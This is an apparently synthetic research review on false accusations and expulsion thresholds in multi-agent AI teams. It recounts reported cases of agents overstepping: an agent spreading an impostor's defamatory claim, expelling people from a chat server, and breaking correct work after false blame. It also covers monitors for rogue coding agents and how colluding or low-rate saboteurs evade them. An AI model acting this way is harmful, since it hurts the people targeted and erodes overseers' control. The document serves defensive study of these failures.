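The table shows the attack success rate, here the share of questions the team got wrong. Each figure is an average over five sets of 100 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In the comparison attacks, two malicious agents worked independently.

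| Model | Stronger of two independent attacks | Targeted suppression |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 47.8% |

Coordination helped the attackers with two of the models but made almost no difference with the larger Qwen model. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 57.2% for what appears to be the same DeepSeek test. The rate also measures wrong answers, not how often the team ignored the target. The attackers also promoted a wrong answer, so some of their success may have been unrelated to the target's reputation.

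### Investigating the critics

GroupGuard, the defence in the same paper, treats a burst of criticism as a reason to investigate the critics:

1. An auditor agent labels each message as support, criticism or neutral information, and records who sent it to whom.
2. It looks for a victim, meaning an agent that receives unusually heavy criticism from a few sources and quickly loses support.
3. It gives the main critics a multiple-choice test about conflicts at work. In one question, a colleague finds a missing check in the agent's code. Thanking the colleague and fixing the code scores 0.1, while recruiting supporters to defend the code scores 1.
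4. If the test exposes an agent as malicious, the system permanently removes the links that carry its messages to others.

This protects the accused better than the method of Wu and colleagues, which counts disagreement against the agent that others disagree with. Against targeted suppression, GroupGuard's average detection accuracy ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the model. G-Safeguard, the pruning defence compared with INFA-Guard earlier, came within about two points of it. Tao and colleagues report that GroupGuard raised the accuracy of teams of ten from 59.7% to 86.7%. They report similar gains for teams of 20, but the accuracy figures are identical to the detection rates for teams of five, so they may be a mistake.

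Honest critics can look like attackers. On four of the five question sets, 81% to 87% of the agents that GroupGuard flagged during targeted suppression were malicious, but on programming tasks only 71% were. The programming teams included a code reviewer, whose job is to find fault with other agents' work. Tao and colleagues consider these figures high enough to avoid silencing honest critics often. But GroupGuard cuts an agent's links permanently, so a reviewer it flags by mistake cannot return.

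The published rule for finding victims also fits the attack poorly. It requires the criticism of an agent to exceed the team's average by two standard deviations, which in a team of five is the maximum possible, reached only when one agent receives all the criticism. The rule also requires a score below 0.6 for how widely the criticism is spread among its sources. A single critic scores 0, but two attackers who criticize the victim equally score 0.69 and so fail the requirement. Detection hardly changed when the researchers raised the first threshold to three or four standard deviations, which no agent in a team of five can reach. Either their code differs from the published rule, or the checks for the other two attacks caught the attackers.

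### Accusations that the accused believes

A false accusation can do harm even if no teammate believes it, because the accused agent may act on it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which an agent had finished its work correctly and was then blamed for a later problem. The agent had evidence that supported its work but could not get the facts that would settle whether it was at fault. The safe response was to leave the work unchanged and ask for more evidence.

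In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway and caused an outage. The worst-performing model damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged correct work after finding evidence that it was correct.

An attacker could use this weakness to make a false accusation true, because once the agent has broken its own work, the logs correctly record that it caused the outage. A confession is also weak evidence, since some models accept blame for faults they did not cause. Mao and colleagues reduced the harm by 74% with a control that used live signals from their benchmark to restrain the agent. A team using this control would need its own source of those signals.

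### Defamation on an impostor's orders

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents email accounts, long-term memory and access to a chat server, and invited 20 researchers to try to make the agents misbehave. In case study 11, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent named Ash. She told Ash that a person called "Haman Harasha" was threatening the owner and all Jews, and ordered it to warn everyone it could.

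Ash emailed the claim to its whole contact list and others, and people began asking about it within minutes. It also tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension prevented it. An earlier case showed how the impersonation worked: Ash detected a false display name in a channel where it already knew the sender's permanent user ID, but accepted the same name in a new private channel.

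In case 11, Ash passed on a rumour about a human without verifying the claim or the sender's identity. An impostor could use the same method to accuse another agent, though the case does not show that agents would expel a teammate because of such a rumour.

Another case shows that a false accusation can lead to exclusion, although the victims were again human. An outsider persuaded Ash to keep its rules in an online document that the outsider could still edit. The outsider then added a list of "banned members" with their alleged offences. When asked to enforce the list, Ash removed the people on it, including researchers, from the chat server.

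### A warning that helped

Agents can also use the same channels to warn each other of real risks. In case study 16, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later shared summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was sending them both the same series of requests, apparently to learn about their systems.

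Mira had received those requests too, so it could compare the warning with its own experience. It asked their owner for guidance and decided to refuse further file requests from that researcher. This response was also narrower than a ban, so a mistaken warning would have done less harm.

The same two agents checked an accusation less well in case study 15. A researcher posing as their owner emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They rightly rejected the claim, but their check was to ask the suspected account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further support, although both had relied on the same account's answer. These are single cases, so they don't show how often agents respond in these ways.

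### Making an honest agent do the harm

An attacker can also frame a teammate by getting it to carry out the harmful act. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in teams without a central controller. Each agent does part of a task and delegates the rest to a teammate, so no agent sees the whole process. In "delegated falsification", a malicious agent gets an honest one to give the user a wrong answer. If the log shows only who delivered the answer, the honest agent gets the blame.

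The researchers tested teams of four, one of them malicious, on problems that required combining information held by different agents. They counted only problems the team had solved without an attack, and only runs in which the malicious agent took part. Delegated falsification succeeded in 86% of these runs with gpt-6.1-sol and 91% with the weaker Qwen3.8-27B, although the second figure comes from only about 22 runs. When the malicious agent gave the wrong answer itself, the attack succeeded every time. Delegated falsification was less reliable because the honest agent sometimes noticed the falsehood and answered correctly.

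### Signed records of who asked for what

Laws and colleagues propose a signed record of every delegation. Each agent signs a message stating what it did, what work remains and which agent should do it. As in the robot swarms' blockchain, each message also contains a hash of the previous message, which exposes any altered or missing step.

Suppose malicious agent M asks honest agent A to tell the warehouse manager, falsely, that there are 90 parts, and A does so. A signed the false report, but M signed the request that led to it. A method that identifies only the author of a text would not clear A, because A did write the report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes one such method, which builds traceability into the text as agents generate it.

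An auditor first checks the signatures and hashes, then has a language model read the record and name the culprit. The auditor named the attacker in 99% of the delegated falsification cases. Across all 13 attacks in the study, it included the attacker among its suspects 98% of the time on average. In four of those attacks, the agents detected the tampering as they worked, but the evidence narrowed the suspects only to two agents, one of whom was honest.

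A simpler prompt, given the same signed record, identified the attacker in 92% of the delegated falsification cases. Because both prompts used the record, the comparison does not show how much of the success depended on it. The signatures and checks took almost no time compared with running the language models.

The auditor's instructions state that exactly one agent is malicious and require the auditor to name one even if none looks guilty. Laws and colleagues intend the auditor for use when the user already suspects an attack. But the team of Qwen agents got 62% of its tasks wrong with no attacker present, so if a user ran the auditor after every wrong answer, it would often accuse an innocent agent.

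*VerifyMAS* (2026), a method for tracing failures, uses instructions that protect accused agents better. The model must leave out any agent that only followed a faulty teammate's instructions, unless that agent's own actions contributed to the failure. The model may also name nobody if it cannot confidently identify a culprit.

### Checking the claim and the accuser

A signed record shows who made a request or an accusation, but not whether the accusation is true. Ash could have detected the impostor by requiring its owner's digital signature, but it would still have spread a false claim if its real owner had made one. The team therefore also needs to check the claim itself.

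In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents decided whether to cooperate with one another after reading public gossip. Two colluding attackers praised each other, falsely criticised honest agents and never cooperated. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared reports and discounted the false criticism. However, the attackers' refusal to cooperate gave the others a reason to distrust them, so a liar that otherwise behaved well would be harder to detect.

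Comparing reports also works poorly when most of the reporters are lying. In simulations for *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), slanderers gave honest peers the lowest possible rating. The system wrongly condemned almost no honest agents while the slanderers were a minority, but it condemned nearly all honest agents as the slanderers approached half the raters.

A team can also track how often each accuser has been right. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) applies the beta reputation rule to accusers and credits each new one with one valid report, giving it a starting score of 0.67. An accuser that has made 10 valid reports and 20 false ones still scores 0.36. The paper therefore proposes a version in which a false report lowers the score more than a valid one raises it, much like the uneven trust rules that limit on-off attacks. In theory, the score of any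 agent that makes both valid and false reports then keeps falling, whatever the ratio, so the rule could gradually silence an honest agent that is sometimes mistaken.

The table compares the evidence for the three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records | Tested on language-model agents by Laws and colleagues, with 99% of delegated falsification traced correctly | Cannot show whether an accusation is true |
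| Checking the claim | Tested on language-model agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where most models coped with two liars | Harder if the liars otherwise behave well |
| A cost or record for accusers | Removal of critics tested on language-model agents by Tao and colleagues; the effect of heavier penalties for false reports derived in theory in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* | Can silence honest critics |

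Laws and colleagues also suggest a penalty for accusers but did not test it. If an agent claims that a teammate sent it a message with an invalid signature, the auditor cannot tell which of them is lying, so it records a mark against both. If agent M falsely accuses A, B and C once each, M gets three marks and the others get one each, which exposes M over time.

This depends on their assumption that malicious agents do not collude. If M and an accomplice each accuse A once, A gets two marks and each attacker gets only one, so A, the honest agent, looks the most suspicious. The 13 attacks they tested did not include false accusations of this kind.

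## Where to set the threshold for exclusion

When the evidence about a suspect is uncertain, a team has to weigh the harm from keeping a saboteur against the harm from expelling an honest member. If it can estimate both, it can calculate how sure it must be before it expels anyone.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is malicious, *S* the loss from keeping a saboteur, and *W* the loss from expelling an honest member. If the team keeps the suspect, its expected loss is *pS*. If it expels the suspect, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*W*. Expulsion is better when *pS* is larger than (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as

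*p* > *W* / (*W* + *S*).

Suppose the warehouse team would lose 20 hours of work to a saboteur. Other agents can read agent A's record, so if the team wrongly expelled A, it would lose only the five hours needed to set up a replacement. The team should expel A once *p* exceeds 5/25, or 20%. Agent E is the only one that can read the delivery log, and the team would lose 60 hours by wrongly expelling it. The threshold for E is 60/80, or 75%. If *p* were 50% for both agents, the team should expel A and keep E.

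The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so rough estimates are often good enough. The threshold is lower for a suspect that can do more harm. If E could also delete the stock database, so that keeping a saboteur would lose the team 540 hours, the team should expel E once it is 10% likely to be a saboteur. The same rule gives the 37.5% threshold in the earlier fallback example, where *W* is 3 points and *S* is 5.

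*S* should include only the harm that expulsion would prevent, so it leaves out any false entries E has already made in the notebook.

### Why an alarm is weaker evidence than it seems

Most agents are honest, so even a detector with a low false alarm rate can flag many honest agents. A flagged agent may therefore be less than 95% likely to be a saboteur, even if the detector catches 95% of saboteurs.

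In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that watch coding agents step by step. In a "rogue" run, the agent departs from its task in a harmful way, such as by copying secrets or deleting data. A judge running on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 95.4% of rogue runs and 5.6% of clean ones. In the larger collection of runs, which the researchers built to resemble real use, 8.1% were rogue. At those rates, in 1,000 such runs the judge would flag about 77 of the 81 rogue ones and 51 of the 919 clean ones, so about 60% of its alarms would be right.

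A second detector searched the agents' code and commands for 847 suspicious patterns. It flagged 86.1% of rogue runs but also 77.8% of clean ones. Since only 8.1% of all runs were rogue, about 9% of its alarms would be right, so an alarm barely raises the probability that an agent is rogue. On average, the detector fired five steps before a rogue agent had done anything wrong.

The table shows how the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common rogue runs are. It includes a stricter judge, running on o4-mini, that caught 88% of rogue runs and flagged 0.9% of clean ones.

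| Share of runs that are rogue | Correct alarms, GPT-4.1-mini judge | Correct alarms, o4-mini judge | Correct alarms, pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 50% | 1% |
| 8.1% | 60% | 90% | 9% |
| 20% | 81% | 96% | 22% |

These figures are less certain than they look because the error rates come from 108 rogue and 108 clean runs. The o4-mini judge's 0.9% false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. If it were, only about 60% of the judge's alarms would be right at the middle base rate. The researchers also chose the 8.1% share of rogue runs, and a real team may have far fewer.

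The judge did much worse on a second set of runs, where it flagged 36.4% of clean runs and caught only 62% of rogue ones. At those rates, about 13% of its alarms would be right. Felicia and colleagues consider this set unfairly hard for the judge, because its clean runs came from the same templates they had used to develop detection patterns. Still, the difference is a good reason for a team to measure the false alarm rate on its own work before acting on alarms.

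These rates are also per run, but a team expels agents. If false alarms are independent, an honest agent that completes 20 runs has a 68% chance of setting off at least one. A team that expelled agents at the first alarm would soon lose most of its honest members.

### How many votes to require

Suppose ten honest members vote on whether to expel an honest colleague. Each wrongly votes to expel 5% of the time, and three votes are enough to expel. If their mistakes are independent, they will expel the colleague about 1.2% of the time.

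The risk is much higher if two liars join the ten honest voters and vote against the colleague, because one mistake by an honest voter is then enough to reach three votes. The chance that at least one of the ten makes a mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The table compares three thresholds. In its last column, the suspect is a real offender, and each honest voter has a 50% chance of noticing.

| Votes needed | Honest member expelled, no liars | Honest member expelled, two liars | Offender expelled |
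|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2% | 40% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 8.6% | 83% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 1.2% | 62% |

Each liar in effect lowers the threshold by one vote. A team that expects two liars can require five votes instead of three to get back to 1.2%, but it will then miss many more offenders. In the revocation game, requiring more votes brought a similar gain in protection, but the votes took longer to collect.

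The 1.2% figure also assumes that the voters make mistakes independently. Johnson (2026) points out in *Deliberative Curation*, a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, that agents running on the same language model do not judge independently. If all ten voters always made the same mistakes, they would expel an honest colleague 5% of the time, and requiring more votes would not lower that rate.

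It is more realistic to assume that voters share some of their mistakes. Suppose something misleads all ten voters at once 2.5% of the time, and each voter makes enough separate mistakes to still be wrong 5% of the time overall. The chance of a wrongful expulsion is then about 2.7%, more than twice the original figure, and requiring five votes reduces it only to 2.5%. A team therefore gains more from voters that run on different models or look at different evidence than from extra votes by copies of one model.

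A team can also vary the number of votes it requires from case to case. In *Intrusion-aware Alert Validation Algorithm for Cooperative Distributed Intrusion Detection Schemes* (2009), a sensor node checks an alert with one, half or all of its trusted nodes, depending on the level of threat. Under the cost rule, a team has reason to require fewer votes when the suspect is more dangerous, and more when the penalty would do more harm to an honest member.

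### Blocking an action instead of expelling an agent

A team can set a much lower threshold if a false alarm does little harm. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ORBIT* with GPT-5.4 agents that worked on several software problems in a shared set of files. In the attack runs, one compromised agent tried to insert security flaws into the code. A monitor running on the smaller GPT-5 Nano checked each action and blocked any that seemed suspicious enough.

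The researchers tried three blocking thresholds on the same 50 tasks, with and without an attack. A lower threshold blocks more actions. Useful work is the share of software problems the agents solved when there was no attack.

| Blocking threshold | Attack success rate | Useful work | Change in useful work | False blocks in harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72% | 55.5% | – | 0 |
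| 0.9 | 30% | 59.5% | +4.0 points | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 58.0% | +2.5 points | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 52.0% | −3.5 points | 27 |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of the 50 harmless tasks (28%). Even so, the change in useful work could have been due to chance.

The monitor blocked individual actions rather than expelling agents, so an agent could try another approach after a block, and the agents still finished every harmless task. If each false block had expelled the agent, teams would have lost a member in more than a quarter of the harmless tasks. The experiment therefore supports a low threshold for blocking a single action, but it doesn't show that a team could expel agents on the same evidence.

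The difference matters more when attacks are rare. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stopped nine more attacks out of 50 but caused 24 more false blocks in 50 harmless tasks. If one task in 100 involved an attack, the team would get about 260 extra false blocks for each extra attack it stopped. That may be acceptable if the team only has to retry once after a false block, but not if it loses a member.

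Hagag and colleagues used fixed attack scripts, so an attacker that adapted to the monitor would probably succeed more often. The monitor also gave no protection against two colluding agents, whose attack succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor. Each agent's actions looked harmless separately, so the monitor blocked almost nothing even at its lowest threshold.

False alarms can do little harm when a team has information to spare. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran memory filters on ordinary conversations with no attacker. One filter withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and a blind review found a good reason for only two of 50 sampled decisions. Yet the filter had no detectable effect on accuracy, perhaps because the agent had up to ten memories to draw on for each question. Bhowmik contrasts this with an earlier test of a detector for malicious instructions,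 in which false alarms cut the useful work of GPT-4o from 69.0% to 41.5%. Neither test involved expelling agents, but the results differ enough that a team should measure *W* instead of guessing it.

### What more evidence is worth

The cost rule assumes that the team must decide at once, but the team can often wait for another observation. Suppose 8.1% of agents are malicious and misbehave in every run, and the GPT-4.1-mini judge has flagged a suspect once, so *p* is 60%. If the judge's errors are independent, a second flag raises *p* to 96%, and a second run without a flag lowers it to 7%.

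The table shows what a second run is worth for agents A and E, with the losses used earlier.

| | Agent A (replaceable) | Agent E (only specialist) |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice after one alarm | expel | keep |
| Expected loss from deciding now | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Expected loss from deciding after a second run | 0.7 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Value of waiting | 1.3 hours | 10.1 hours |

The team should wait if the harm it expects from the suspect during the second run is less than the value in the last row. Waiting is worth far more for E, because either mistake about E would do a lot of harm. It is worth little for A, which the team can simply replace. The team could make waiting safer by giving the suspect a test task with no access to anything important, although a careful saboteur might behave well during a test.

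*Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions (Extended Version)* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, a robot's chance of misjudging a malicious neighbour falls exponentially with the number of observations.

But a team that reconsiders its verdict after every observation also has more opportunities to be misled by chance. In the voting example, an honest member has only a 1.2% chance of being excluded in any one vote, but about a 50% chance of being excluded at some point over 60 separate votes.

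*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for robots that avoids this problem. Each robot distrusts its neighbours at first and collects trust scores for each incoming communication link. It uses these scores to calculate a range of plausible values for the link's true average score. The range narrows as scores arrive, and the chance that it ever misses the true average stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%, however often the robot checks.

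The robot uses a link only when the whole range is above 0.5. Kaminsky and colleagues suggest that it abandon a link when the whole range is below 0.5, which would rarely happen to an honest link. When the range includes 0.5, the robot keeps collecting scores.

In a test of the method, five honest robots had to agree on a direction. Three malicious robots each posed as three members, so false identities outnumbered honest robots by nine to five. To classify every link correctly, the honest robots needed an average of 51 scores per link with the limit at 1%, 40 at 5% and 29 at 20%.

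An earlier method needed only 24 scores, but it trusted some malicious robots at first and accepted about 70 of their messages per trial. In every trial, the honest robots then settled on a direction outside their starting range. The new method accepted no malicious messages in 35 trials. Its delay was also shorter than the full 40 scores, because after about 21 the honest robots could all reach one another through trusted links.

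The guarantee assumes that a link is either compromised or honest for the whole task. Kaminsky and colleagues leave open the problem of attackers that start or stop partway through.

### Responses between keeping and expelling

The team's third choice is to isolate a suspect by cutting off its access while someone investigates. Suppose the team loses six hours by doing this, whether or not the suspect is honest, and the investigation always finds the truth. For agent E, the team expects to lose less than six hours by keeping it when *p* is below 30%, and by expelling it when *p* is above 90%. The team should isolate E when *p* is between those values, as it is after the single alarm that made *p* 60%.

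For agent A, isolation is never the best choice when it takes this much time. The worst case for A is a *p* of 20%, where keeping and expelling it each have an expected loss of four hours. Graded responses are therefore most useful when a member is hard to replace or an investigation takes little time.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting the state of AI agents, describes how a team could carry out such an isolation:

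1. A monitoring program that detects a possible attack marks the agent as "under review" and gives a short reason.
2. A coordinator compares the alert with other alerts and with the agent's recent state.
3. The coordinator returns the agent to normal, restricts it to a sandbox, or quarantines it.
4. If it chooses quarantine, other programs stop sending the agent tasks, and the operator may cancel one of its credentials.

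The monitor that raises the alarm does not decide whether to exclude the agent, so a single false alarm need not remove it. But the agent could still do harm during review, so if it has dangerous permissions, it should lose them at the first step.

Discounting is another option while the evidence is weak. In several earlier methods, a robot either trusted a neighbour or ignored it. The method in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) also scales a neighbour's influence by how confident the robot is in its judgement of that neighbour, so a neighbour it is unsure about affects the result only a little. Discounting of any kind does not limit what a suspect can do alone.

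Johnson proposes a series of penalties for AI agents: a warning, a limit on how often the agent may contribute, suspension of some privileges, and finally a ban. Many agents remember nothing between sessions, so a warning may have no effect on them. The system therefore enforces the later penalties itself and informs the operator, who may be able to repair the agent.

Johnson's protocol treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and consistent bias as a sign of malice. If an agent seems to be malfunctioning, the protocol reduces its voting weight and puts its contributions in a slow review queue, but does not count this as a penalty. The normal penalties apply if nobody repairs the agent within a fixed time. An attacker could presumably add random errors to get the milder treatment, but only until the time runs out. Johnson's simulation never triggered any of the penalties, so there is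 no evidence yet of how well they work.

### Staying just below the threshold

An attacker that knows the threshold can do as much harm as the threshold allows. Suppose a team uses the GPT-4.1-mini judge and expels any agent that the judge flags in more than 10% of runs over the long term. The judge wrongly flags an honest agent in 5.6% of its runs. A saboteur can therefore misbehave in almost 5% of its runs before the judge flags it in 10% of them.

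Lowering the limit to 7% would reduce this to about one run in 64, but the team would then also expel an honest agent whose unusual work set off false alarms 8% of the time. The robots that reported just inside the accepted range exploited the same kind of allowance.

Attackers can also delay their removal by doing some honest work. *DART* (2026) describes a simulation in which three of 22 language-model agents were saboteurs. Two of them corrupted 70% and 60% of their tasks and did the rest properly. The system eventually quarantined all three saboteurs and no honest agents, but the two agents' honest work lowered their average anomaly scores and delayed their quarantine. Both still attacked very often, and a saboteur that corrupted one task in 20 would be much harder to detect.

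*Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) shows mathematically that robots take longer to identify neighbours that attack rarely. A more lenient threshold protects honest neighbours from exclusion but slows detection further.

A team could try to hide the limit, as the voting robot swarms did, or vary it at random. Counting serious offences more heavily, as Johnson's protocol does, also helps. A team may be able to tolerate one bad summary in 20, but it should set no allowance for serious offences such as deleting a database.

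### When too few members are left

A threshold that suits a full team can be wrong for a smaller one. Suppose a job needs six agents and the team starts with nine, any of which can do the work. While the team has agents to spare, it loses five hours by wrongly expelling one, and with *S* at 20 hours the threshold is 20%. Once only six are left, expelling another stops the job. If the team would lose 180 hours as a result, the threshold rises to 180/200, or 90%. A team that still used 20% could stop the job over a 30% suspicion.

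Wrongful exclusions also increase the attackers' share of the team. By Lamport and colleagues' rule, a team of eight that doesn't use signed messages can withstand two Byzantine members. It can still do so after excluding one honest member, but not after excluding two.

Voting rules can also fail when a team is small. If a rule always requires three votes, a team of four can expel a member only if the other three agree, so one accomplice can protect a saboteur. *Data-centric Misbehavior Detection in VANETs* (2011) raises a similar problem for cars, which may have too few neighbours to vote out an offender. If the rule instead requires votes from 30% of the other members, a team of 11 needs three votes but a team of seven needs only two, so two liars in the smaller team can expel anyone.

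One protection is to require a minimum number of voters, as Johnson's protocol does for formal votes on whether to accept a piece of information. If too few agents take part, a designer can treat silence as consent, refer the case to an arbiter, or reject the proposal. Silence should not count as consent to an expulsion, because an attacker could then remove members whenever the others were busy.

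A team can also set a minimum size below which it stops expelling members automatically. If another member comes under suspicion at that point, the team can isolate it while an operator investigates, bring in a replacement before expelling it, or switch to a fallback policy that needs fewer members. Readmitting wrongly excluded members also helps, but only if the team does so before it becomes too small to work.
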